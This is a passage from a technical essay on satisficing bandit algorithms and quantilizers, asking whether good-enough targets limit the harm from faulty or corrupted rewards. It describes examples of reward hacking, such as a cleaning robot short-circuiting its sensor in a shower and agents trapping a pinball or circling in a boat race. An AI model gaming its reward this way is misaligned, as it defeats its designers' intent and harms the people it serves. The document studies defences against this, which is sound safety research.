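When D is 0, this is ordinary Thompson sampling. With a larger D, the learner prefers arms it has already tried. Suppose the company starts with C, knows that the best possible average is 0.90, and sets the tolerance to 0.30, so the bar is 0.60. As data on C accumulates, nearly all the draws for C fall around 0.65, and the learner rarely tries anything else. If it had started with E, it would have stayed with E. Of the three designs, this one behaves most like Simon's searcher, and the order of search decides the result. Russo and Van Roy note that the order isn't essential and could be random. How much a random order protects against a faulty arm depends on the mix of arms, which the next sections cover.

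Unlike S, this threshold depends on the best arm. With finitely many arms, a learner that doesn't know the best average uses the highest of its own draws as R*. A faulty arm can therefore raise the threshold for all the others. Without E, the best help page is D at 0.70, and a tolerance of 0.15 sets the threshold at 0.55, which C and D both meet. With E, the threshold rises to 0.75 and only E meets it, whereas a fixed S of 0.55 wouldn't change. A company that asked for "within 0.15 of the best" would get the page with the misleading window, although it never asked for the maximum.

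Russo and Van Roy also define regret differently. Their satisficing regret sums R* − D minus the reward at each step, including negative terms, so a play above the bar makes up for a play below it. It differs from ordinary regret only by a constant, so a learner that switched from C to E would lower its satisficing regret, and the measure doesn't reward stopping for its own sake.

### What the learner saves by stopping

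Russo and Van Roy measure the difficulty of a goal by the information, in bits, that the learner needs in order to know which arm to play. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Finding the best of a million arms takes about 20 bits, and the figure grows with the number of arms. Finding the first arm within 0.05 of the best, when averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, takes about 5.7 bits even if the number of arms is infinite. Their general bound on regret has two parts:

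Regret ≤ shortfall of the target/(1 − α) + √(Γ × I/(1 − α²))

The first part is the regret from aiming for less than the best option. In the second part, I is the information needed to identify the target and Γ is roughly the regret incurred per bit. The discount factor α, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, which favors learning quickly. In the example with noiseless rewards and infinitely many arms, when α = 0.99, ordinary Thompson sampling has a regret of 50 and the satisficing version has at most 10. When α = 0.9999, the figures are 5,000 and at most 100.

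So the satisficing learner collects more reward than the maximizer whenever time is short, and Russo and Van Roy's simulations support this. One simulation has 400 advertisements whose revenue depends partly on known features and partly on the individual ad. Over the first 50 periods, satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per period, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling, which kept switching away from ads that were already doing well.

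Satisficing may not reduce optimization pressure when time is short. A maximizer with a short deadline may spend the whole time exploring and never exploit anything, good or faulty. A good-enough learner with the same deadline finds something that scores well and stays on it. If the measured reward is faulty, the good-enough learner could do more harm in the time available because it is better at getting the reward.

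### Targets that the learner computes itself

The designers chose the target "the first arm within D of the best" by hand. A tolerance only caps the loss, so a target that is easier to learn may well satisfy the same cap, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) explains. In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), Arumugam and Van Roy instead have the learner work out its own target at every step. They use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how far one can compress a message for a given amount of error. Here the message is the learner's knowledge of the arms, and the error is the loss from playing a worse arm. Among all targets whose expected loss stays within the tolerance, the learner aims for the one that needs the fewest bits.

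The result is BLASTS, short for Blahut-Arimoto satisficing Thompson sampling, after the classic procedure that solves the compression problem. Instead of a cut-off, it produces a set of probabilities:

Chance of aiming for an arm ∝ q × exp(−β × shortfall²)

For each arm, the shortfall is how far it falls below the best arm in the learner's current draw, and q is how often the learner aims for it across all draws. The parameter β sets how strict the learner is. Suppose q is the same for all five help pages and the learner's draw matches their true averages.

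| β | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 8% | 22% | 28% | 41% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 98% |

According to *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a tolerance of 0 gives the same guarantee as ordinary Thompson sampling, up to a constant factor. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 allows any arm and requires no information. Between these extremes, the learner spreads its choices more evenly than a maximizer does. E is still its most likely choice at every β above 0, and it sometimes chooses B because there is no fixed threshold to rule B out. A moderate β makes the learner less extreme by making it less selective overall, without favoring the middle of the range.

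Stopping at the first acceptable arm is therefore less common than the word "satisficing" suggests. Satisficing Thompson sampling does it, and so does SAT-UCB if the programmer picks a suitable rule for step 1. SELECT tends towards the maximizer, and BLASTS approaches it as β rises.

### A faster way to the best arm

Several researchers have found that a good-enough goal can help a learner reach the optimum. Russo and Van Roy set the tolerance to 3/√T, where T is the number of plays, so it fell from about 0.25 for runs of 150 plays to 0.016 for runs of 36,000. In their simulations, ordinary regret grew in proportion to √T, the best possible rate for that problem. The tolerance determined how much the learner explored in each run.

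Michel and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with SAT-UCB+, a simplified version of SAT-UCB that skips the random exploration in step 2. When they set the threshold slightly above the best arm's average, ordinary regret became nearly constant, and the algorithm did better the closer the threshold was to that average. They couldn't prove a constant bound for this version. Like Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's optimal level, the threshold gives the learner a rough idea of how good the best arm is.

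*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) applied the compression idea to neural-network agents that learn tasks of many steps. In one test environment, three rivers meet at the starting point. The agent can swim up any of them, and the river with the strongest current has the largest reward at its far end. With a low β, the agent settled for an easier river and a smaller reward. With a higher β, it went for the largest reward, and at one setting it learned to do so faster than the same kind of agent without the satisficing step. Arumugam and Van Roy had already seen this pattern in bandits in 2021.

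The tests were small, and Arumugam and colleagues describe two of them as "unit tests" of their main hypothesis. They also point out that β has to suit the problem, so the designer must tune it. That weakens the case for calling such an agent restrained, because a designer who tries several values of β and keeps the one with the highest reward is choosing the agent that is best at getting reward.

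In the latest version of their paper, Feng and colleagues add a pricing test calibrated with real data on avocado sales. SELECT beat every algorithm they compared it with, both when some price met the threshold and when none did. When none did, they scored the algorithms by ordinary regret, the measure used for maximizing algorithms.

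## What does the learner do when the threshold is out of reach or conditions change?

The constant-regret guarantees for SAT-UCB and SELECT hold only if some arm's average reward meets the threshold and these averages stay fixed. A designer can rarely check either condition beforehand, because the learner has yet to estimate the averages.

### Falling back on maximizing

Suppose the company sets S at 0.95, which none of the five help pages reaches. Satisficing regret now grows with every visitor, so Michel and colleagues judge the learner by ordinary regret instead. They reason that an unreachable threshold gives the learner no useful information, so it can't hope to beat a standard bandit algorithm. They designed SAT-UCB to match one. Once every arm's upper bound has dropped below S, it chooses as UCB1 would, and in the long run

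Ordinary regret ≤ (the sum of 2/Δ over all arms except the best) × ln T

where Δ is the arm's shortfall from the best arm. For the help pages, this is about 26 presses times the natural logarithm of the number of visitors.

When the threshold S is out of reach, SELECT follows its usual procedure. Its candidates keep failing the test against S, so it keeps starting new rounds, each beginning with a longer run of a maximizing algorithm. Feng and colleagues prove that its ordinary regret matches the maximizing algorithm's, up to logarithmic factors.

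Both groups present this as a strength. Michel and colleagues write that SAT-UCB achieves "the best of both worlds" and call it "particularly versatile" in their plain-language summary. That is reasonable, since a threshold is often a guess. A cloud operator who asks for 99% of requests on time when only 98% is possible would rather have the configuration that reaches 98% than an arbitrary one. Feng and colleagues show the alternative in a simulation with four arms, whose averages run from 0.2 to 0.8, and a threshold of 1.5. Phased Exploration, an older algorithm that assumes the threshold is reachable, tries all arms evenly when none looks acceptable. Its ordinary regret grew in proportion to time, while SELECT, with Thompson sampling as its maximizing algorithm, did about as well as Thompson sampling alone.

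The operator's preference makes sense if more measured reward is better. If the reward is faulty, the fallback gives a maximizer to anyone who sets the threshold too high. With S at 0.95, SAT-UCB would need roughly 12,000 visitors to establish that no page is good enough, and about 11,000 of them would see E, because E is the last page whose upper bound stays above 0.95. After that, the learner chooses as UCB1 would, which also means showing E to nearly everybody. The company would see no difference in the pages its visitors get, and SAT-UCB doesn't report the switch. A programmer could easily add a message, but it would arrive after those 11,000 visitors had seen E.

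Removing the fallback would not make the objective any more moderate, since minimizing satisficing regret under an unreachable S already amounts to maximizing.

### A target that keeps the learner searching

Some good-enough learners do not maximize when they miss their target. One is the risk-sensitive rule of Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, which scores each arm by its number of plays times its average's distance from the threshold. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, use this rule as a model of how animals and people choose while a goal is still unmet. They show that it amounts to playing the arm with the highest value of

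Estimate = (1 − share) × S + share × average

where "share" is the fraction of all plays that went to the arm. The target therefore works like a prior belief about every arm, and the learner has to give an arm a large share of its plays to override that belief. When the learner neglects an arm, the arm's estimate drifts back toward S, although the learner has forgotten none of its data.

If the learner's current arm has an average above S, this drift does no harm, because an estimate of about S isn't high enough to make the learner switch. If no arm reaches S, the current arm's estimate sinks below S while the neglected arms' estimates rise toward it, until one overtakes and the learner tries that arm again. The learner keeps switching, and tends toward a balance in which each arm's share of the choices, multiplied by its shortfall from S, is the same. On the help pages, with S at 1.0, E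 would get about 51% of visitors, D 17%, C 15%, B 10% and A 6%. The learner would lose about 0.16 of a press per visitor indefinitely.

Shinriki and colleagues simulated 1,000 eight-armed bandits with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. They measured ordinary regret, partly to compare the rule with Thompson sampling and partly because satisficing regret under an unreachable target shows little more than how steeply each learner's losses rise. With the target fixed at 1.0, the rule's regret grew linearly.

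Shinriki and colleagues then let the learner lower its target. It finds the arm with the best average so far and sets the target slightly above that average, by a margin that shrinks as evidence against the other arms builds up. If E has an average of 0.90 and its only serious rival, D, has an average of 0.70, the target would still be 1.0 after five visitors to D and about 0.91 after twenty. This version had much lower regret than the fixed target and beat SAT-UCB+, although they have no proof that the adjustment is optimal.

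That is an improvement by ordinary regret, but ordinary regret rewards a learner for concentrating on the top arm. The fixed target left about half the visitors on pages other than E. The lowered target stays just above the best page found, so no page ever meets it, and the learner moves more and more visitors to E. Lowering the target in small steps until some page meets it would have the same result, because the page with the highest average would qualify first. Michel and colleagues leave adaptive thresholds to future work, and the adaptation they have in mind also moves the threshold toward the best arm's average.

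The fixed target spreads visitors over both good and bad pages, and E still gets the largest share, so it is not a safety measure either.

### When an acceptable arm stops being acceptable

Satisficing regret can grow with the number of plays T if the arms change, even when at least one arm always exceeds the threshold S. In *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) divide the T plays into L periods. Each arm's average reward is fixed within a period but can change between periods, and in every period at least one arm's average exceeds S. If the learner knew when the changes came, it could restart a satisficing algorithm each time, and its satisficing regret would be proportional to L and independent of T. If it doesn't know, the best guarantee any algorithm can give is of order L log T whenever there is at least one change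 (L ≥ 2).

Their hard case has only two arms, one with an average of S + Δ and the other with S − Δ, which trade places at every change. For any learner, some schedule of changes makes satisficing regret at least of the order of

L × ln(Δ²T/L) / Δ

A learner that has settled on an arm must keep checking it, and checking is harder when the arm can change. If the learner has settled on arm D in a fixed world, D's average over all its visitors becomes steadier with time. False alarms, in which bad luck makes D look unacceptable, die out, and the total loss from them is finite.

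Now suppose that after 100,000 visitors the company changes its product, D's instructions go out of date, and D's average falls from 0.70 to 0.50. D's average since the start would stay above 0.60 for another 100,000 visitors, during which D would get 10,000 fewer presses than a page at the threshold. The learner therefore has to judge D by its recent visitors. But short runs are noisy no matter how long the learner has been running. Even if D hasn't changed, about one in nine runs of 20 visitors has an average below 0.60. A learner that reacted to such runs would keep returning to its search and showing A and B, and its regret would grow in proportion to time. To keep false alarms rare over T visitors, it must require an amount of evidence that grows with log T. After each real change, it keeps showing the bad page while it collects that evidence, which adds to its regret.

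Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves the L log T rate. It plays only one arm, its "leader", and tests that arm's average over the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on plays. If any of these averages is too far below S to be due to chance, it drops the leader and plays all the arms in turn until one has a recent average clearly above S. With their margins and a million visitors in total, it would detect D's fall after about 15,000 visitors and lose about 1,500 presses.

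This loses a modest amount of reward, because the logarithm of T grows by only half as T goes from ten thousand visitors to a million. The learner's return to searching matters more for restraint.

Suppose E was an ordinary bad page, with an average of 0.10, when the learner settled on D. A redesign later put E in the misleading window and its average rose to 0.90. The learner wouldn't detect the change because it was showing D to everybody, and in this respect settling does protect visitors. Then D's instructions go out of date and the algorithm resumes its search. E needs about 2,000 new visitors to clear the threshold by the required margin, while C, whose average is still 0.65, needs about 65,000 in all, so the learner would almost certainly make E its leader.

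Once on E, the learner would have little reason to leave, because E's window gets presses whether or not it helps people. The honest pages, C and D, lose presses when a change in the product makes them less helpful, and the learner may then leave them. So over a long enough run, it is likely to end up on E, even if it began on an honest page.

Zhang and colleagues identify a special case in which satisficing regret is again constant. One arm must stay above S throughout, and no arm may fall from acceptable to unacceptable, although arms may rise. Under these conditions, the simplest algorithm of Michel and colleagues has a satisficing regret that depends on neither T nor L. It plays the arm with the highest running average if that average is at least S, and otherwise picks at random. It does not need to check for declines because no acceptable arm becomes unacceptable. Zhang and colleagues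 say that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and leave open which weaker conditions would be enough. For the help pages, the conditions rule out D's fall but allow E's rise.

Real changes can also break the assumption that every period has an acceptable arm. If the new product made C and D fall below 0.60, E would be the only acceptable page. Without a page like E, the threshold would be out of reach again and the learner would start to maximize, even though nobody had changed the threshold. A good-enough learner can be relied on to find something acceptable and stop only if the threshold stays reachable and the option it settles on does not decline.

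### Asking for less

The designer can make both problems less likely by choosing a low threshold. At 0.40, four of the five help pages are good enough, and D can fall to 0.50 without setting off a new search. The company gives up some quality because the learner may now settle on B, and E still qualifies. But the learner has three honest pages to settle on, whereas a threshold of 0.80 leaves it only E.

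To choose such a threshold with confidence, the company must know that some page reaches it. The best evidence is the record of a page already in use. If years of records show that B averages 0.50, then a threshold of 0.50 is reachable. But the company could then keep showing B with no satisficing regret, and it wouldn't need a learner. It wants a learner because it hopes to find something better than B, and any threshold above B's average is a guess about pages it hasn't tested.

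Michel and colleagues mention related work on conservative bandits, which does start from a known baseline arm. The learner may fall only slightly below the baseline while it converges on the best arm. This limits how it explores but doesn't change which arm it ends up choosing, so on the help pages it would still arrive at E.

The company can base the guess on other evidence, such as how similar pages do elsewhere. But for the threshold to restrain the learner, the company needs to know what an honest page can achieve, and it can't learn that from button presses alone. It also needs a rough idea of how far honest pages may decline while the learner is running, because a threshold that leaves no room for decline may be out of reach within a year. For an agent that aims at a total over many steps, the designer would have to know which totals are feasible from any situation the agent might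 end up in.

The company could learn what honest pages achieve by asking a sample of visitors whether they had solved their problem. If it did this for every page, it could choose pages by their answers and ignore the button. A threshold is more useful when the company can thoroughly check the pages for only a few questions and must apply what it learns to hundreds of similar ones. If honest pages for the checked questions usually reach 0.65, 0.50 is a reasonable threshold for the rest, provided they are no harder to answer.

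## Does stopping the search early protect against a faulty reward?

Stopping early can protect against a faulty reward if the learner draws its options at random from a source that seldom produces faulty ones, and if a reasonable fraction of them meet the threshold. Such a search is equivalent to a quantilizer, which safety researchers designed to limit the damage from a faulty reward, so the quantilizer's guarantee applies. Bandit algorithms search in other ways, and most of the differences weaken the guarantee.

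### A random search is a quantilizer

Suppose the company has 1,000 pages that answer the same question. A learner draws one at random, finds out its average measured reward, and keeps it if the average is at least the threshold S. Otherwise it puts the page back and draws again. Some pages may be more likely to be drawn than others. For instance, the learner could draw each page as often as an experienced member of staff would recommend it. Call the distribution of draws, whatever it is, the trusted distribution. Let P(a) be the chance that a single draw gives arm a, and let q be the chance that it gives an arm that meets the threshold.

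The learner ends up on an acceptable arm a if it draws a straight away, or draws one unacceptable arm and then a, or two unacceptable arms and then a, and so on:

Chance of ending on a = P(a) + (1 − q) × P(a) + (1 − q)² × P(a) + … = P(a)/q

An arm below the threshold has zero chance of being picked, so the learner picks among the acceptable arms in proportion to their probabilities under the trusted distribution, as a quantilizer does with the top fraction q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer similarly, with a threshold on expected value and chances proportional to the underlying distribution. In practice, the designer of a quantilizer chooses q, which determines the threshold, whereas the company chooses the threshold S and q follows from it.

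Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers and proved a limit on the harm they do. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions costs at most 10 times as much, on average, as following the trusted distribution itself, and one that picks from the top 1% costs at most 100 times as much. Here the cost of an arm is any harm that the measured reward leaves out, and it is never negative. In general:

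Expected cost of the chosen arm ≤ (average cost under the trusted distribution)/q

The proof is that the learner picks no arm more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, so no arm can contribute more than 1/q times its usual share of the cost. This holds even if nobody knows which arms are faulty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

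Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pages meet the threshold and that one of these 100 is harmful. Like page E, it has the highest measured reward. It does 100 units of harm to each visitor who sees it, and the other pages do none. With even draws, the trusted distribution does an expected 0.1 units of harm per visitor, q is 0.1, and the bound is 1 unit per visitor. The learner ends up on the harmful page one time in a hundred, so its expected harm is exactly 1 unit per visitor. A maximizer that finds the best arm always ends up on the harmful page and does 100 units of harm per visitor.

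The advantage shrinks as the company raises the threshold:

| Pages that meet the threshold | q | Average number of draws | Chance of ending on the harmful page | Expected cost per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100% | 100 |

The harm equals the bound in every row because the only harmful page meets the threshold. If that page's measured reward were below the threshold, the learner would never keep it.

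### What the search itself costs

The bound covers the arm that the learner keeps, but the learner also shows visitors the pages that it rejects. Suppose for now that one visitor is enough to reveal a page's average. Draw number n happens only if all the earlier draws failed, which has a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ and says nothing about what draw n will bring. Every draw that happens therefore has the trusted distribution's average cost. Wald's identity, a standard result about sums with a random number of terms, adds up the draws:

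Expected cost of the search = expected number of draws × average cost of a draw = (average cost under the trusted distribution)/q

This figure equals Taylor's bound and gives a second way to prove it. The learner keeps one of the pages it drew, so if no cost is negative, showing that page once can't cost more than the whole search.

Stopping early protects visitors during the search, and it protects them more when the learner needs to try fewer pages. In the example, the random search takes 10 draws and does 1 unit of harm on average. SAT-UCB and UCB1 both begin by playing every arm once, so one of their first 1,000 visitors is certain to see the harmful page, which does 100 units of harm. If rewards are noisy and the learner needs 20 visitors to judge each page, the random search's average harm rises to 20 units, and SAT-UCB's harm also rises if it returns to the harmful page.

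The company can also roughly estimate q from the number of draws. A search that ends after 10 draws suggests q is around 0.1, while one that takes 5,000 suggests q is tiny and the guarantee nearly worthless. The company could tell the learner to give up after, say, 50 draws and go back to the page already in use. The search would then cost at most 50 times the trusted average, however few pages were acceptable.

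### Why some assumption about the fault is necessary

Taylor's bound assumes that the trusted distribution has a low average cost. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask what an agent can do when it knows less than that. Their agent moves between states, or situations, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function produces from the true one. They measure the agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the truth from the start.

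The setting covers both mistakes in reward design, as in the boat race, and equipment faults. In one example, a house-cleaning robot learns that it can get the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

Without any assumptions about how the reward is corrupted, no agent does well in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing every possible world with one in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. The worst-case regret of any agent is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For the robot, the reward for the shower may be faulty and the reward for baking cakes genuine, or the other way round. A threshold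 doesn't help, because the robot could be satisfied with either.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier. They assume that at most k of the n states are corrupt, that the agent can always get from one state to any other, and that it can stay in a state for as long as it likes. They also assume that good states are common, meaning that at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on for every level. They note that tasks other than bandits and toy problems rarely let an agent stay where it is. When the agent can stay, choosing a state to stay in is much like choosing an arm to keep playing.

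Even then, maximizers can fail almost completely. An agent that maximizes observed reward goes to a corrupt state if that state scores highest. Another kind of agent treats the observed reward only as evidence, works out how likely each state is to be corrupt, and maximizes the true reward it expects. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent can do equally badly. Once it has seen every state, it settles on the one whose observed reward best suggests a high true reward, but nothing it has seen rules out that this state is corrupt. They construct cases with only two corrupt states in which both agents have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step with n states, or 0.99 with a hundred.

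### Choosing at random above a threshold

Their remedy is an agent that wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random among those with an observed reward of at least S, and stays there. In the worst case, all k corrupt states are above the threshold and have a true reward of 0, while the honest states above it have a true reward of exactly S. So:

Average true reward ≥ S × (1 − k/number of states above S)

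A higher threshold improves the first factor and worsens the second, because it leaves fewer honest states to dilute the corrupt ones. Since good states are common, at least (1 − S) × n states clear the threshold, and the best compromise is S = 1 − √(k/n). The average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(k/n))²

When one of 1,000 states is corrupt, S is about 0.97, at least 32 states reach it, and the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time. The agent's regret is at most 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the two maximizers.

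This agent visits every state, including the corrupt one, before it chooses, so its protection comes from choosing at random among the acceptable states rather than from stopping early. The random searcher with the 1,000 pages makes the same kind of choice. Stopping early spares it most of the visits, but the random draw determines where it ends up.

Choosing at random helps only because faults tend to affect the options a maximizer would choose. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the corrupt states were scattered at random, randomizing would achieve nothing. In the example of the 1,000 pages, if the harmful page were equally likely to be any of them, whatever its measured reward, a maximizer would end up on it one time in a thousand. The random searcher would too, because the page would have a 1/10 chance of meeting the threshold and then a 1/100 chance of being picked from the hundred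 pages that did. In the boat race and the shower, the fault itself gives the option its high score, so a maximizer finds it.

They also speculate that in the boat race, a threshold about 20% below the circling agent's score might allow many ways to win, and that a randomly chosen one would probably be a proper race.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles had a reward of 0.1. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard maximizing algorithm, took a random action 10% of the time, and a softmax version chose each action with a probability that rose with its estimated value.

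The table gives the average true rewards. The last column is for an agent that chooses with equal probability among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Random above S = 0.2 | Random above S = 0.5 | Random above S = 0.8 | Even pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

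Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The agents that chose at random above a threshold got about the same observed reward as Q-learning and far more true reward. With two or four goal tiles, their results were close to those expected from choosing with equal probability among the tiles above the threshold, as the theory predicts. The same tiles are above all three thresholds, so the value of S shouldn't matter.

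With one goal tile, though, the two higher thresholds gave much less than 0.45, and the paper does not explain why. The results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that settles on one tile gets either about 0.9 or nothing.

The guarantee that assumes good states are common didn't cover these grids, since most tiles had a reward of only 0.1. For tasks in which the agent can't stay in one state, Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that chooses among whole strategies, but its bound is often much weaker, and they intend the agent for theoretical purposes only.

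They see random choice as the option for agents that have only the reward to go on. An agent that can also learn about a state from elsewhere can sometimes find its true reward. They prove that the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get a report from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2k states when at most k are corrupt, so that the correct reports outnumber the corrupt ones. A survey of visitors after they have left the help page would be such a report.

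### Quantilizers that learn from people

A trusted distribution can come from watching what people do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true performance as the measured reward plus a hidden part that the designers left out. The idea is that a teacher may forget to state a rule but will still mostly follow it, so the hidden part is not too bad on average in the teacher's demonstrations. If the average hidden loss in the demonstrations is L, and the hidden part never raises performance, a quantilizer has this guarantee:

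Expected true performance ≥ (quantilizer's average measured reward) − L/q

Suppose L is 0.02 and the average measured reward is 0.45 over all demonstrations, 0.60 over the best half, 0.75 over the best tenth and 0.85 over the best hundredth. The guarantee is 0.43 for copying all the demonstrations, 0.56 for the best half, 0.55 for the best tenth and −1.15 for the best hundredth. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilizing risky because a designer who keeps lowering q, the fraction copied, may see better and better results until the quantilizer suddenly fails.

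The guarantee also depends on the measured reward not understating the true value by much. Suppose one page in ten has a hidden loss and another tenth of the pages have an equally large hidden benefit. The average hidden loss is zero, so the trusted distribution looks harmless. But the pages that meet the threshold may be those with the hidden loss, and a learner that keeps only those pages gets the losses without the benefits that offset them.

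Carey shows that when hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only copying the demonstrations has any guarantee. When losses are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximizing, depending on the numbers. *When to use quantilization* adds that copying is also best when the measured reward hardly differs between options, since departing from what people do gains little. It warns against agents that maximize a mixture of reward and similarity to the demonstrations, because they tend to settle on one action, which may have an unlimited hidden loss.

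Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line, but the measured reward was how far right it was. In Hopper, a simulated robot should move forward without falling, but the measured reward was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the measured reward was the game's score, which a player can drive up by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for doing that. The quantilizers learned to copy the human attempts with the highest measured reward, from collections of 901 attempts for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

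On all three tasks, an agent that maximized the measured reward scored well on it but badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better than this agent. Another baseline was an agent that copied all the attempts, good and bad. The quantilizers clearly beat it only in Hopper, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two tasks, although the abstract says that quantilizing outperformed the baselines. Carey's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball. So on these tasks most of the safety came from staying close to what people did, and selecting the better attempts helped in only one of the three.

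### Where bandit algorithms differ from a random search

Most bandit algorithms choose the order in which they try arms. Suppose the company trains a model to predict which of the 1,000 pages will get the most presses. Half the time, the learner draws from the ten pages with the highest predictions, all of which meet the threshold and one of which is the harmful page. Otherwise it draws evenly from all 1,000. Each draw now has about a 5% chance of giving the harmful page and a 55% chance of giving a page that meets the threshold, so the learner ends up on the harmful page about 9% of the time instead of 1%. The learner is still a quantilizer, but it no longer draws from the distribution that the company trusts.

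SELECT goes further in this direction because it uses a maximizing algorithm to find its candidates. MIRI discusses a similar objection to satisficing, that an agent with a good-enough goal might build a maximizer because the maximizer's choice will meet the threshold. It replies that maximizing is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because a quantilizer would avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so were bizarre under its trusted distribution. Satisficing regret contains no such distribution, so it gives SELECT's designers no reason to avoid a maximizer.

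Noise matters too, because a learner can't see an arm's average and has to test it. Let p(a) be the chance that arm a, once drawn, passes the test and the learner never drops it afterwards, and let q* be the average of p(a) over the trusted distribution. If the learner draws again whenever it drops an arm and judges each draw on fresh data, then

Chance of ending on a = P(a) × p(a)/q*

Since p(a) is at most 1, Taylor's bound still holds with q* in place of q. The danger is that q* may be much smaller than the share of acceptable arms.

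Suppose the learner shows each page it draws to 20 visitors, keeps it if at least 12 press the button, and drops it if its running average ever falls below 0.60. Of the 1,000 pages, 900 average 0.50, 99 honest pages average 0.70, and the harmful page averages 0.95. About 70% of the pages that pass the first test average below 0.60 and passed by chance, but the learner eventually drops them. It permanently keeps about 72% of the honest pages it draws, and it nearly always keeps the harmful page if it draws it. It therefore ends up on the harmful page about 1.4% of the time, slightly more than that page's 1% share of the pages that average above 0.60. If the honest pages averaged 0.62, however, the learner would keep only about 18% of them and would end up on the harmful page about 5% of the time.

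Stricter tests make this worse. Suppose there are 99 honest arms and one faulty arm, each equally likely to be drawn. At the pass rates calculated earlier for the fourth round of SELECT, an arm that passes is the faulty one about nine times in ten. A designer who wants the protection of a random search should therefore use a test that honest arms pass about as often as faulty ones, even though more arms that fall short will also pass.

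None of this helps if faulty arms are common among the acceptable ones. If 30 of the 100 acceptable pages used the misleading window, a random search with perfect tests would end up on one of them 30% of the time. This could easily happen if the company generated the pages with a system trained to get presses, because the pages would already have been strongly selected for presses before the learner saw them. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their average error, and they have no answer. For a bandit, whether the distribution can be trusted depends on who wrote the list of arms and how.

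What the learner draws from also matters. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with many actions, of which one leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1 and all the others lead to the same corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that adds randomness to its actions spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. Their own agent draws at random from the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time. Similarly, drawing from a thousand pages that include 300 slight variations on one trick is worse than drawing from a list of distinct approaches, each with an equal chance.

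Taylor's bound applies to a single choice, but a bandit learner settles on a choice and then repeats it. In the example with 100 acceptable pages, the learner has a 1% chance of settling on the harmful page. It would then show that page to every later visitor, because the page's measured reward stays acceptable. Otherwise, it does no harm after it settles.

If the learner instead made a new pick from the 100 acceptable pages for every visitor, the expected harm would be the same, but the harmful page would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the first 100 visits. Settling on one page is therefore safer when a single showing is a disaster. When the harm is small and builds up, a new pick each time may be better, because about one visitor in a hundred would be harmed, and the company could learn of the problem from their complaints while most visitors were still getting a good page.

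Fresh draws also cause difficulties when choices affect one another. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated choices only if the costs are assumed to be independent.

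## What do experiments show about thresholds and reward hacking?

Random search protects against a faulty reward only if the source it draws from seldom produces faulty options. The safety case for satisficing in trained AI systems rests on a similar assumption, that finding a reward hack takes more optimization pressure than finding the intended behavior. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describes this as the idea behind satisficers and quantilizers. If it is right, an agent that optimizes less will usually stop before it reaches the hacks. Experiments support this for some kinds of faulty reward and contradict it for others.

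### True value that rises and then falls

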